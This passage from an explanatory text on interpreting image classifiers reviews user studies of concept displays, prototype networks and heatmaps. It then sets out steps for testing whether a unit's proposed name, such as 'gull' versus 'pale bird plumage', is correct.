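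Sixt and colleagues based the concept display on ICE, Zhang and colleagues' method for factorising a layer's activations, but used a version that allows negative entries. They extracted ten concepts and kept the five that correlated most with the network's score. Each row showed five example images with the concept's region highlighted.

The third display used counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a picture that receive a different score from the network. The network was invertible, meaning that one can calculate the picture that produces any given list of activations. If $z$ is the list for a picture $x$, and the score is $w \cdot z + b$, then adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the weights $w$ to $z$ changes the score by

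$$\Delta = \alpha\, (w \cdot w) .$$

Running the network backwards from $z + \alpha w$ gives the altered picture. Each row of the display showed one picture changing gradually as its score moved from one animal towards the other.

Participants marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and explained their answers in writing. The researchers removed 48 people whose explanations were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, leaving 192. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

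| Attribute | Relevant? | Plain examples (71 people) | Counterfactual images (62) | Concept display (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | no | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | no | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

#### Why the concept display did so badly

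The plain examples beat the concept display on every attribute, by 27 points for colour and by 77 for background. The concept display's score is also lower than guessing would explain. Suppose someone ignores the display and answers "relevant" with probability $q$ each time. Three attributes are relevant and two are not, so the expected score is

$$\frac{3q + 2(1-q)}{5} = \frac{2+q}{5} ,$$

which lies between 40 and 60 per cent. A score of 32 per cent suggests that the display pushed people towards wrong answers. Since they had only two options, 81 per cent of them must have called the background relevant, while only 46 per cent said so of the legs.

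The written answers explain part of this. Many people expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently. One participant expected only the legs and the nearby part of the spine to be highlighted, but the highlighting covered at least the whole animal in every image. Colour, block shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so no highlighted region can single out one of them. Leg position is also a relation between the legs and the spine, which is hard to show with a patch. The concept grid had only 8 by 8 cells, so the highlighting may well have included some background around the animal, which would help explain the errors there.

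The test may have put concept displays at a disadvantage. Sixt and colleagues designed the images to challenge existing methods, and they predicted that overlapping properties would cause trouble. Even the five selected concepts correlated only weakly with the network's score, between 0.21 and 0.34. A different layer or a different way of finding concepts might have done better. But overlapping properties are common in photographs too, such as the whiteness and shape of a gull.

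The displays also contained different information. The plain examples showed the network's output for each picture, so people could compare what "very certain" Peekies and Stretchies looked like. The concept display omitted the output because the correlations were so weak that labelling concepts as more Peeky or more Stretchy might have confused people. Participants were asked about the network's decision, but the concept display showed them where a concept was active, not how it affected that decision.

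With plain examples, only 59 per cent of people correctly called colour relevant, and the figure was 49 per cent in a preliminary study with 43 valid participants. Many expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. One person dismissed colour because some Peekies and some Stretchies were blue, but a network can use a colour that is only more common in one class.

Counterfactual images were significantly better than plain examples for leg position and colour, but worse for background. The difference in overall scores, 84.5 against 80.8 per cent, was not significant. The counterfactual images had slight changes in background colour, about a tenth as large as the changes in the animal's colour. Of the 21 people who said they had noticed the background changes, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

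### When people know what to look for

Achtibat and colleagues got a much better result for concept displays. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations for pictures with a border and answered yes or no when asked whether the border had affected the prediction.

The 125 participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in five groups of 25. One group saw the Concept Relevance Propagation display, which combines an attribution map for each important unit with example images in which that unit was most relevant. The other four groups each saw ordinary attribution maps from a different method, with one map per prediction.

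| Display | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. People were significantly more accurate with the concept display than with any of the four alternatives, and Grad-CAM came second. This is good evidence that people can learn more about a decision from prototype images and maps for separate units than from one map for the whole prediction.

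Three differences help to explain why people did so much better here than in the experiment by Sixt and colleagues. They knew about the border beforehand, so they had to check only one cue instead of weighing five attributes. A border also has its own pixels at the edge of the picture, so a map can mark it without marking anything else. Finally, the display traced relevance from the prediction back to the units, so it showed what had contributed to the decision.

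However, the study had no group that saw only plain examples. People shown pictures with and without borders, sorted by the classifier's output, might have found the answer easily. We therefore can't tell whether the concept display is better than the simple baseline that did so well in Sixt and colleagues' study. We also can't tell how much the maps and example images each contributed, because they always appeared together.

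Participants rated the best display the least clear, and the detailed maps from Integrated Gradients and ordinary relevance propagation the clearest. The Integrated Gradients group was also the most confident, at about 77 per cent, although its answers were hardly better than guesses. The concept group was almost as confident, at about 76 per cent. As with single features, people's confidence was a poor guide to how well the display worked.

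#### The 52 per cent result

Kim and colleagues, who introduced concept activation vectors, found in 2017 that attribution maps can fail to show people why a network made a decision, even when they know the possible causes. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, each with a word printed at the bottom. In one version of the training set, the word always named the right class. In others, a random word replaced it in some or all of the pictures. They then tested each network on pictures without words. A network that still did well must have been using the picture.

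Fifty people then looked at attribution maps for two of the networks, made with two different methods. After seeing four images from a class with their maps, they rated how important the picture and the word were to the network on a ten-point scale. They rated the more important one higher only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They were very confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones.

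The scores from concept activation vectors, by contrast, closely followed the results of the test without words. But Kim and colleagues had made one vector for the picture and one for the printed word, so the calculation compared only two concepts named in advance. It couldn't have revealed a third cause that nobody had thought of, such as the yellow of a taxi.

Nobody tested whether people would have understood the scores either. The experiment compares people's reading of maps with a number produced by a program. It shows that the program can rank two suspected causes, which is useful to someone who already has causes in mind. Someone who sees the nine gulls and has no cause in mind would first have to think of water as a possibility.

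### Predicting what the model will choose

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to work out which of four kinds of scene a classifier would choose for a photograph. Most participants received explanations that listed named concepts with weights. In one published example, a bed adds 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracts 1.5. The explanations included no prototype images or maps, so the experiment mainly tests how many concepts people can handle.

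Participants marked which concepts they saw in the photograph, and a program added up the weights for each class $k$:

$$s_k = \sum_c w_{k,c}\, m_c ,$$

where $m_c$ is 1 if the participant had marked concept $c$ as present and 0 otherwise. Three groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class, all of which the classifier had assigned to that class.

| Explanation | Concepts in the photograph that people found | Classifier's choice predicted correctly | Median time per photograph |
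|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

All four groups did well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With more concepts, people took longer and missed a larger share of them, but the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed.

Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy for the concept groups by taking the class with the highest score from the concepts each participant had marked, so a participant's result depended only on spotting objects. Participants also predicted which class the classifier would choose, but the accuracy figures don't use those predictions. Perfect marking would have given 100 per cent accuracy, because the researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the classifier's choice. The figures therefore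 measure how much marking errors lowered accuracy, and are only weak evidence of how well people understood the explanation.

People in the example group had to make the prediction themselves, but they still came within 5 points of the best concept group and took less time. If the groups were about equal in size, with 31 people each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the concepts offered little or no advantage over example images.

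But people can predict the classifier's choice without knowing the reason for it. Someone who sees that a new photograph resembles the ten bedrooms can predict "bedroom" even if they don't know whether the classifier relies on the bed, the lamp or the wallpaper. Example images suit this task well, and a good score with them shows less understanding than a good score in the test by Sixt and colleagues.

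After seeing how simplicity traded off against correctness, 82 per cent of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent preferred 64. The experiment didn't test whether people reason worse with 64 concepts than with 32.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well explanations help people decide whether to believe a classifier, in 19 studies of 50 people each. It compared two part-prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and BagNet. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for an ordinary classifier. BagNet is itself a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches, so its heatmap shows the actual evidence for a class.

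In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers left out the class names so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. The bird pictures came from the Caltech-UCSD collection of 200 species, which most people can't tell apart.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference in points |
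|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. The difference between the two columns measures how much the explanations helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. It was largest for ProtoPNet and close to zero for ProtoTree on birds and BagNet on ImageNet.

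In the second task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and picked the class they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. When the classifier had identified the bird correctly, participants picked the right class in 71.2 per cent of cases with Grad-CAM, 54.5 per cent with ProtoPNet, 45.6 per cent with BagNet and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree. Grad-CAM did best here, although it had been one of the weakest when people saw a single explanation. People may learn little from one heatmap alone but more when they can compare it with the maps for other classes.

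When the classifier was wrong, however, people shown Grad-CAM maps picked the correct species only 26.4 per cent of the time, though they identified the classifier's choice 53.6 per cent of the time. They could partly tell from the maps what the model had decided, but not that it was wrong. With BagNet, they picked the correct species in 32.0 per cent of these cases and identified the classifier's choice in 30.0 per cent.

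People's low score at identifying the classifier's choice with BagNet is surprising, since they only had to find the map with the strongest evidence. Kim, Meister and colleagues think that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart. People can therefore be given an exact account of the computation and still not see which class the model chose.

#### Were the prototype displays fair?

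A full explanation from ProtoPNet contains ten prototypes for a class, with their source images, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. Kim, Meister and colleagues removed most of this after pilot studies and kept the pairs of matched regions. For ProtoTree, which makes up to ten decisions in a row, participants had to make only the last two themselves.

Davoodi and colleagues object that this hides the activation values and separates the prototypes by class, which isn't how many part-prototype networks work. They also consider fine-grained ratings of vague qualities unreliable. Hiding the activation values matters for ProtoPNet, because strong and weak matches count differently in its decision and participants couldn't see which were which. The published scores may therefore underestimate what a patient viewer could learn from the full display. But ProtoTree's full explanation overwhelmed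 people in the pilot studies, so a complete display isn't necessarily better.

The results for ProtoTree were probably poor because people's judgements of similarity hardly correlated with the network's similarity scores, so their answers about whether a prototype was present in the photograph differed from the network's. Difficulty understanding decision trees wasn't the cause, since people answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple example correctly.

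Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 per cent more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 per cent more accurate for a high-risk use. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they learned their scores. Several said they had expected a better score, and none said they had expected a worse one.

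### Confirmation bias

Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an idea and neglect evidence against it. Suppose the bird classifier labels a photograph of a tern "gull" and displays the nine gulls to explain the label. The viewer, who has already seen the label, looks for similarities and finds a white bird over water in every picture. These similarities seem to confirm the label, and the viewer doesn't consider that nine terns would have matched the photograph at least as well.

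A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a prediction is right if wrong predictions often come with convincing explanations too. By Bayes' rule, a convincing explanation multiplies the odds that the prediction is right by the share of right predictions with convincing explanations, divided by the same share for wrong predictions. For Grad-CAM on birds, these shares are 72.4 and 67.2 per cent, a ratio of about 1.08. If a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, a convincing heatmap should therefore raise a viewer's belief in a prediction from 80 to only 81 per cent. For ProtoPNet, the ratio is about 1.37, and belief should rise to about 85 per cent. A viewer whose belief rises much further is relying too heavily on the explanation.

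The HIVE results are the most direct evidence of this kind. They show that people given an explanation often fail to reject a wrong prediction. They don't show how much the explanations raised belief in the predictions, because no group judged predictions without one. With the class names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging. People who expect software to be right would have accepted most of the wrong predictions even without explanations.

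To isolate the bias, researchers would have to keep the explanation the same and change what people believe about the answer. Müller's 2025 railway experiment comes close, because participants judged the decision before they saw the explanation. When they agreed with the decision, they gave the AI an average of 44 to 51 points, even if the pictures shared only an irrelevant detail such as clothing. When they disagreed, they gave it an average of only 33 to 41 points, even if the pictures matched closely. This fits confirmation bias, but the instructions said that ratings could take into account whether the decision was correct, so participants may have been following the instructions when they marked down an AI they thought was wrong.

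The border experiment fits this explanation as well. With all five kinds of display, people were better at recognising that the border had mattered than at recognising that it hadn't. They knew about the border, so they may have looked for signs of it and found some. But a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern.

Confirmation bias also can't explain all the poor results. People who compared four explanations weren't told which class the classifier had chosen, so they had no given answer to confirm, but they still did little better than guessing when the classifier was wrong. The explanations for the correct class apparently didn't stand out, so a more sceptical viewer would have had the same difficulty.

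Most of these participants were crowd workers or volunteers from a university pool, and none of the experiments tested people who would use such a classifier in their work. Kim, Meister and colleagues say that an ideal study would involve bird experts. An expert who saw the tern might reject the label "gull" before looking at any explanation. Showing a row for the runner-up class next to the row of gulls would at least let other people notice that both fit the photograph.

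## Checking a display before anyone relies on it

Viewers who see only a row of gull images are unlikely to notice that the name under it is wrong, so whoever makes the display has to look for the error first. The steps below go roughly from least to most effort.

| Step | Error it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show images from the whole activation range | A name that fits only the strongest images | A second look at the existing ranking |
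| 2. Add near misses and the least-activating images | A name for something that merely accompanies the concept, or an overlooked property that suppresses the unit | An hour or two of searching |
| 3. Write the name down as a prediction | A name so vague that any result would fit it | A few minutes |
| 4. Test the prediction on new images | A coincidence in the probe set | Finding or generating a few dozen pictures |
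| 5. Change one thing in an image and measure the response | Confusion between properties that share the same pixels | Careful editing, including control edits |
| 6. Change the unit and watch the output | A unit that is active but irrelevant to the decision | Access to the network's internals and some programming |
| 7. Test the display on people who did not make it | A display that only its maker understands | Participants' time |

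### Images from the whole range

Choosing a broader sample by rank works poorly because the image in 25,000th place may have an activation of zero. A better method is to divide the range from zero to the highest activation into equal bands and draw a few images at random from each.

For the gull unit, this gives the familiar row of gulls with activations of 10, a row of other pale birds with activations of 2, and the images near zero. The unit now has more possible names: "gull", "water", "white shape on blue" and "pale bird plumage".

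Part-prototype networks need a different solution, because each stored prototype is a single region of one training image. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, changed the network so that a prototype covers a small ball in the space of activations. If $d$ is the squared distance from a region of the new photograph to the ball's centre, and $r$ sets the ball's size, the similarity is

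$$s = \min\left\{ \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon},\; \log\frac{r+1}{r+\epsilon} \right\} .$$

The second term caps the score, so all regions inside the ball get the same score. The display can therefore show any training region inside the ball as an equally valid view of the prototype.

In one example, the ordinary network, ProtoPNet, recognized a male ruby-throated hummingbird, and its display showed a single stored region that contained a red throat. A viewer would conclude that the red throat was the evidence. The modified network's display showed several regions, some with grey throats, which suggested that the concept was broader and included the grey head and its transition to the white breast.

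The modified networks were about as accurate as the originals, but the size of the balls needs tuning. Balls that are too large mix unrelated regions. When Ma and colleagues made the balls too small in one network, only about 61 of 202 prototypes contained any training region, and removing the empty ones lowered accuracy from 85.4 to 81.5 per cent.

### Near misses and the bottom of the ranking

A near miss is an image that shares most of the top images' visible properties but lacks the one the label names. For "gull", near misses include a white sail on the sea, an egret and an empty lake. If the probe set has none, the maker has to find them elsewhere.

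Stevens and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder feature in CLIP with near misses. The feature responded to pictures of Rio de Janeiro's skyline, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana. It didn't respond to pictures of Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag, which makes "South America" and "flags" unlikely names. Without those two pictures, "Brazil" would have been one of several reasonable guesses.

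If the images that activate a concept least all show long-necked birds, the display's maker should test whether adding a long neck lowers the activation before giving the concept a name that doesn't mention neck length.

### Writing the name as a prediction

Before running the new pictures, the maker should write down which ones will activate the unit, which will not, and what activation counts as a response. A vague prediction such as "something to do with seabirds" fits almost any result, and without a written prediction the maker can explain almost any number afterwards.

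Four kinds of picture are enough to separate gulls from water. Each candidate name implies a pattern:

| Name | Gull over water | Gull on sand | Water without a bird | Sand without a bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| White shape on blue | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Gull | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| Pale bird plumage | active | active | inactive | inactive |

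### The gull and the water

Suppose the maker collects new photographs of each kind and averages the unit's highest activation in each.

| | Water | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Gull | 10 | 9 |
| No bird | 0 | 0 |

The effect of the gull is the average difference it makes on the two backgrounds, and the effect of the water is the average difference it makes with and without a gull:

$$\text{gull} = \frac{(10-0)+(9-0)}{2} = 9.5, \qquad \text{water} = \frac{(10-9)+(0-0)}{2} = 0.5 .$$

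The unit doesn't detect water. Whether the remaining 0.5 means anything depends on how much the photographs vary. If the activations within each gull group have a standard deviation of 2, and there are eight photographs per group, the standard error of both effects is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2 \cdot 8}} = 0.5 .$$

The two groups without birds add nothing because all their activations are zero. An effect of 0.5 could easily be chance, but an effect of 9.5 could not, so eight photographs per group are enough to reject "water" but not to tell whether water slightly strengthens the response to a gull.

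The test also rules out "white shape on blue", but "gull" and "pale bird plumage" predict the same pattern. In the images from the middle of the range, the other pale birds have activations of 2, which should be near zero if the unit responded only to gulls. "Pale bird plumage" therefore fits better than "gull" or "water".

The name is still incomplete. It doesn't explain why gulls activate the unit five times as strongly as the other birds, and nobody has yet tested a white object that isn't a bird. The caption can mention both gaps.

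### Testing with generated images

A maker who can't find suitable photographs can generate them. Ji and colleagues do this to check names automatically. They keep only units whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times the median. They take the 20 images that activate each unit most, crop them to the active region and group similar crops. For each group, they use CLIP to find the two best-matching phrases from a fixed list.

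An image generator then makes new pictures from each phrase. The activation rate is the share of these $n$ pictures whose activation exceeds a threshold $T$, which only 1 per cent of the probe images exceed:

$$AR = \frac{\text{number of generated pictures with } a > T}{n} .$$

Ji and colleagues report an average rate of about 86 per cent, but they calculate it after discarding the names that fall below the average for all names. With only two names, at 0.98 and 0.26, the first average would be 0.62 and the second 0.98. Without the verification step, their average was about 73 per cent. The higher figure describes the names that were kept, which is what a user of those names wants to know, but it doesn't show how many good names the method finds.

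A high activation rate also can't show that a name is too narrow. Generated pictures of gulls would probably activate the invented unit nearly every time, so the name "gull" would pass even though the unit also responds to other pale birds. To catch this error, the maker also has to test the unit on generated pictures of things the name doesn't cover.

The generator can also bring back the original problem, since it may well draw the sea when asked for "a gull", so the request should specify the background. It may also be bad at making the kind of picture the network was trained on. The average rate was 75 per cent for a network trained on satellite photographs, compared with 84 per cent for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated aerial pictures differed visibly from real ones in perspective and texture.

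### Changing one thing in a picture

Two photographs of gulls against different backgrounds also differ in light, distance and the bird's posture, and the maker has to hope that these differences average out. Editing the background of a single photograph avoids this problem because everything else stays the same.

Editing the image is the best way to separate the effect of a gull's whiteness from that of its shape. The display's maker can turn the plumage brown while keeping its pattern of light and dark, or replace the gull with a white sail of the same size. If the unit responds to pale plumage, both edits should lower its activation.

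Every edit needs a control, since the editing itself may change the activation. For example, recolouring a similar area of water shows how much the activation changes when the bird stays white. Only the additional drop from recolouring the bird is evidence about its colour. Editing by hand takes the longest of the steps so far, so it is best kept for names that have passed the others.

### Changing the unit and watching the output

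The tests so far concern what activates the unit. To find out whether the classifier uses it, the maker has to change the unit's activation inside the network and compare the outputs.

One can check a single channel by setting it to zero and seeing which classes lose accuracy. Ji and colleagues did this with neuron 39 of ResNet-50, which responds mainly to cats' eyes. Accuracy dropped mostly for cats and their relatives, as one would expect if the network uses the neuron to recognise them.

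Changing a sparse autoencoder feature takes more steps, because the autoencoder isn't part of the original network. Stevens and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Turn a patch's activations $x$ into the feature list $f$, and rebuild an approximation $\hat{x}$ from it.
2. Record what the approximation misses, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change the chosen feature, which gives a new list $f'$.
4. Rebuild the activations from $f'$.
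5. Add $e$ back, which gives $x'$.
6. Run the rest of the network on $x$ and on $x'$, and compare the outputs.

Adding the error back ensures that flaws in the autoencoder don't affect the comparison. The offsets cancel, leaving

$$x' = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(f' - f) .$$

Changing only feature $i$ adds a multiple of that feature's direction to the network's original activations. If no feature changes, the output stays exactly the same.

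In one example, a classifier built on CLIP had labelled a photograph "blue jay". Stevens and colleagues selected the wing, found a feature whose top images suggested blue feathers, and suppressed it. The classifier then predicted Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another, they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene. A program that labels each part of a picture then labelled the sand as ground or water instead, and its other labels hardly changed.

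These results are persuasive because the researchers could predict roughly what should happen. But they found the features by exploring an interactive display and present mostly selected examples, so we don't know how often a plausible feature fails the test.

In the bird classifier, the maker could set the unit to zero and record the scores for "gull" and an unrelated class, such as "owl", on the new photographs. As a control, the maker should repeat this with another unit that is about equally active. If the gull score falls just as far, the result is only weak evidence about the first unit, and even a clear drop wouldn't confirm that the unit's name is right.

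### Extra checks for concept vectors

The concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues start from a named concept and a set of examples, but the resulting direction may represent something other than that concept. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) recommends three checks that need little computation.

They advise learning the vector in several layers, since the layers can disagree about whether a concept supports a class. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a late layer suggested that stripes raise the scores for tiger and leopard, while earlier layers suggested that they make no difference. If $p$ is the share of layers in which the measured sensitivity is higher than for random vectors, the agreement between layers is

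$$S = \lvert 2p - 1 \rvert .$$

Across 6 classes and 16 concepts, the average score was 0.87, so the layers mostly agreed. But 14 per cent of the scores were 0.5 or lower, and in those cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

Comparing the vectors for different concepts can show whether they overlap. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise striped triangles of any colour. The vector for "red" partly represented triangles, so a test using it suggested that redness mattered to the class. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures of striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red.

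The third check is whether the vector depends on where the concept appears. In a convolutional network, one can arrange the vector as a grid and calculate its length at each position. If the stripes are on the left in every example picture, the vector may represent "stripes on the left".

The researchers then tried these checks on a network that recognises melanoma. When they used random skin images as the contrast, the linear classifiers used to find the vectors for medical concepts were 50 to 65 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75 per cent when the contrast images were ones without the relevant structure. But the vector for "regular vascular structures" was then more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other.

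The likely reason is that both vectors had the same contrast images, so both learned mainly that such structures were present. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the sensitivity scores for these concepts had no clear meaning, even though the scores agreed across layers and looked medically sensible. A display of such a vector should therefore include the contrast images as well as the examples.

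### Testing the display on other people

The maker knows the results of all these tests and can no longer see the display as a stranger would, so the people who test it should not have helped make it or heard the concept's proposed name.

The photographs from the two-by-two test are good for checking what people have learned from the display. Someone who has studied it predicts whether the unit will respond to a gull on sand, and then to an empty lake. A person who has concluded that the unit detects water will get both predictions wrong. The standard forced-choice test would not have revealed this mistake.

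A second group should answer the same questions without the display. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the difference:

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation}) .$$

In the 2021 experiment with partly covered photographs, this difference was only 6 to 8 percentage points.

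For agreement between people, the survey suggests Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two people give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. If each person answers "active" half the time and they agree on 80 per cent of the pictures, $\kappa = (0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.6$.

Ma and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on their display, which shows several views of each prototype. Participants recruited online saw the explanations for the model's two leading classes on ten bird photographs and tried to pick the class it had predicted. They were right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for people who saw ProtoPNet's single views and the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

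The difference is statistically significant, but participants still got almost four in ten wrong. The two displays also came from separately trained networks, so different prototypes may explain some of the gain. Comparing one view with several views of the same prototypes would settle this.

### Scores that replace the participants

Nobody can run such a test for every unit in a large network. Zimmermann and colleagues released the responses from their 2023 study so that others could develop automatic measures of how understandable a unit is to people.

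Some of these measures rely on similarity between images. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* repeats the forced-choice trials with a program in place of the participants. The program compares the new photographs with the examples using LPIPS, which uses another network's activations to measure how alike two pictures look. Its results agreed with people's for the early layers of ResNet-50, but less well for the later layers, which contain many of the units that people want to name.

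*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear a unit's examples are, whether they show several distinct meanings, and how similar two concepts are. The researchers checked these measures against human judgements and report that they often outperformed the participants.

Such scores can be used to sort thousands of units quickly and find rows worth a closer look. But they are computed from the same example images the viewer sees, so the nine gulls would score well for clarity under any of the four candidate names.

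### Caption and simulate

A second type of score has a language model do the participant's whole task of naming the concept and then predicting activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this method from research on language models to sparse autoencoders for images:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of image patches.
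2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
3. Take the ten images that activate a feature most. For five of them, give a language model the captions and the activations, scaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and ask what the feature responds to.
4. Give a language model this explanation, along with the captions of the other five images and of five random images, and ask it to predict the activation of every square.
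5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the feature's score.

When each square has its own caption, the score can distinguish some names that the forced-choice test can't. In a gull photograph, the captions for squares of open water would be paired with activations of zero, which counts against the name "water". But the test images are either random or from the very top of the activation range, so "gull" and "pale bird plumage" would probably score about the same.

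The researchers tried three kinds of autoencoder on three vision models and three image collections. The 27 combinations had average scores from 0.02 to 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the captions for one combination, its average fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the language model was using the captions. A larger language model didn't necessarily help, since one with 4 billion parameters scored 0.33, the same as one with 26 billion.

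#### Does the score agree with people?

To find out, Chiaburu and colleagues gave people the same two tasks, with images in place of captions and a simpler scale of low, medium and high. The study covered only two features, one for branches and one for water, and took participants 25 minutes on average. The researchers recruited 21 people and kept 16, excluding those who gave no explanation or a very vague one for both features.

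The language model's predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, compared with averages of 0.51 and 0.63 for the participants. Most participants named the concepts correctly but found it harder to predict the activations square by square.

The researchers then compared how well the model and the participants did on each image. Of the 20 test images, they set aside six in which the feature was inactive everywhere, because a correlation needs some variation. For the other 14, the model's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of $r = 0.62$. The 95 per cent confidence interval follows from Fisher's transformation:

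$$\operatorname{artanh}(0.62) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{14-3}} \approx 0.725 \pm 0.591 ,$$

which converts back to a range from 0.13 to 0.87. The agreement could be almost negligible or very strong.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 14 images were independent, when they come from only two features. A more basic limitation is that two features are too few to show whether the features that score well are the ones people understand, which is what a user of the score wants to know. The correlation may show only that some images are easy for both people and the language model. The study is a promising pilot test of whether the method can replace participants.

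A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may have no clear concept, the captions may have left out what matters, or the language model may have guessed poorly. Captions would probably omit an unusual edge or traces of image compression, so even a unit that responds only to one of these would score badly.

#### Common metrics disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their score with six measures researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders, such as how well an autoencoder rebuilds the original activations and how many features are active at once. Across the 27 combinations, only three pairs of measures had correlations stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and two of those had the opposite sign from the one expected.

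The new caption-based score did not correlate strongly with any of the others, including the monosemanticity score, which is also supposed to measure whether a feature has one clear meaning. The two scores can even rank the same two sets of features in opposite orders. In the last layer of DINOv2, on bird photographs, the model's own neurons scored higher than the autoencoder's features on monosemanticity (0.060 against 0.050) but lower on the caption-based score (0.28 against 0.35).

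Part of the disagreement may come from how they calculate the monosemanticity score. It weights the similarity $S_{ij}$ of two images by their activations, scaled to between 0 and 1, and divides by the number of all pairs:

$$MS = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, a_j\, S_{ij} .$$

A rarely active unit therefore scores close to zero, however alike its images are. The gull unit, for example, has an activation of 1 on nine images, 0.2 on 2,000 and 0 on the rest of the 50,000. Even if all the images that activate it were identical, its score could not exceed 0.00007. A low score may only mean that the unit is selective, which is not a fault.

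The researchers conclude that no single measure can establish that a feature is interpretable. For someone making a display, an automatic score can't replace a test like the gull on sand, but a good score is a reason to examine a unit further. A poor score is a weak reason to discard it.

### What the caption should state

Readers can judge a display only if they know how its maker produced it. The caption, or a note next to it, should state:

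- the probe set, including its size and any obvious gaps
- the pooling rule that turned each grid into one score
- $k$, the number of images in each row, and whether the maker skipped near-duplicates
- the colour scale of the maps, and whether all the images share it
- the activation of each image
- how the maker tested the name, with the results.

For the gull unit, it might read:

> **Pale bird plumage (strongest on gulls).** The top row shows the nine highest-scoring of 50,000 images, ranked by maximum activation over a 7 by 7 grid. Each has an activation of 10. They are the only gulls in the collection, and none is away from water. The second row shows nine images drawn at random from other pale birds, each with an activation of 2. The third row shows the nine lowest-scoring images, ranked before negative values become zero. All maps share one colour scale, from 0 to 10. On new photographs,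 mean activation was 10 for a gull over water, 9 for a gull on sand, and 0 for water or sand without a bird. Tests have not yet covered white objects other than birds, or whether the classifier uses this unit to recognise gulls.
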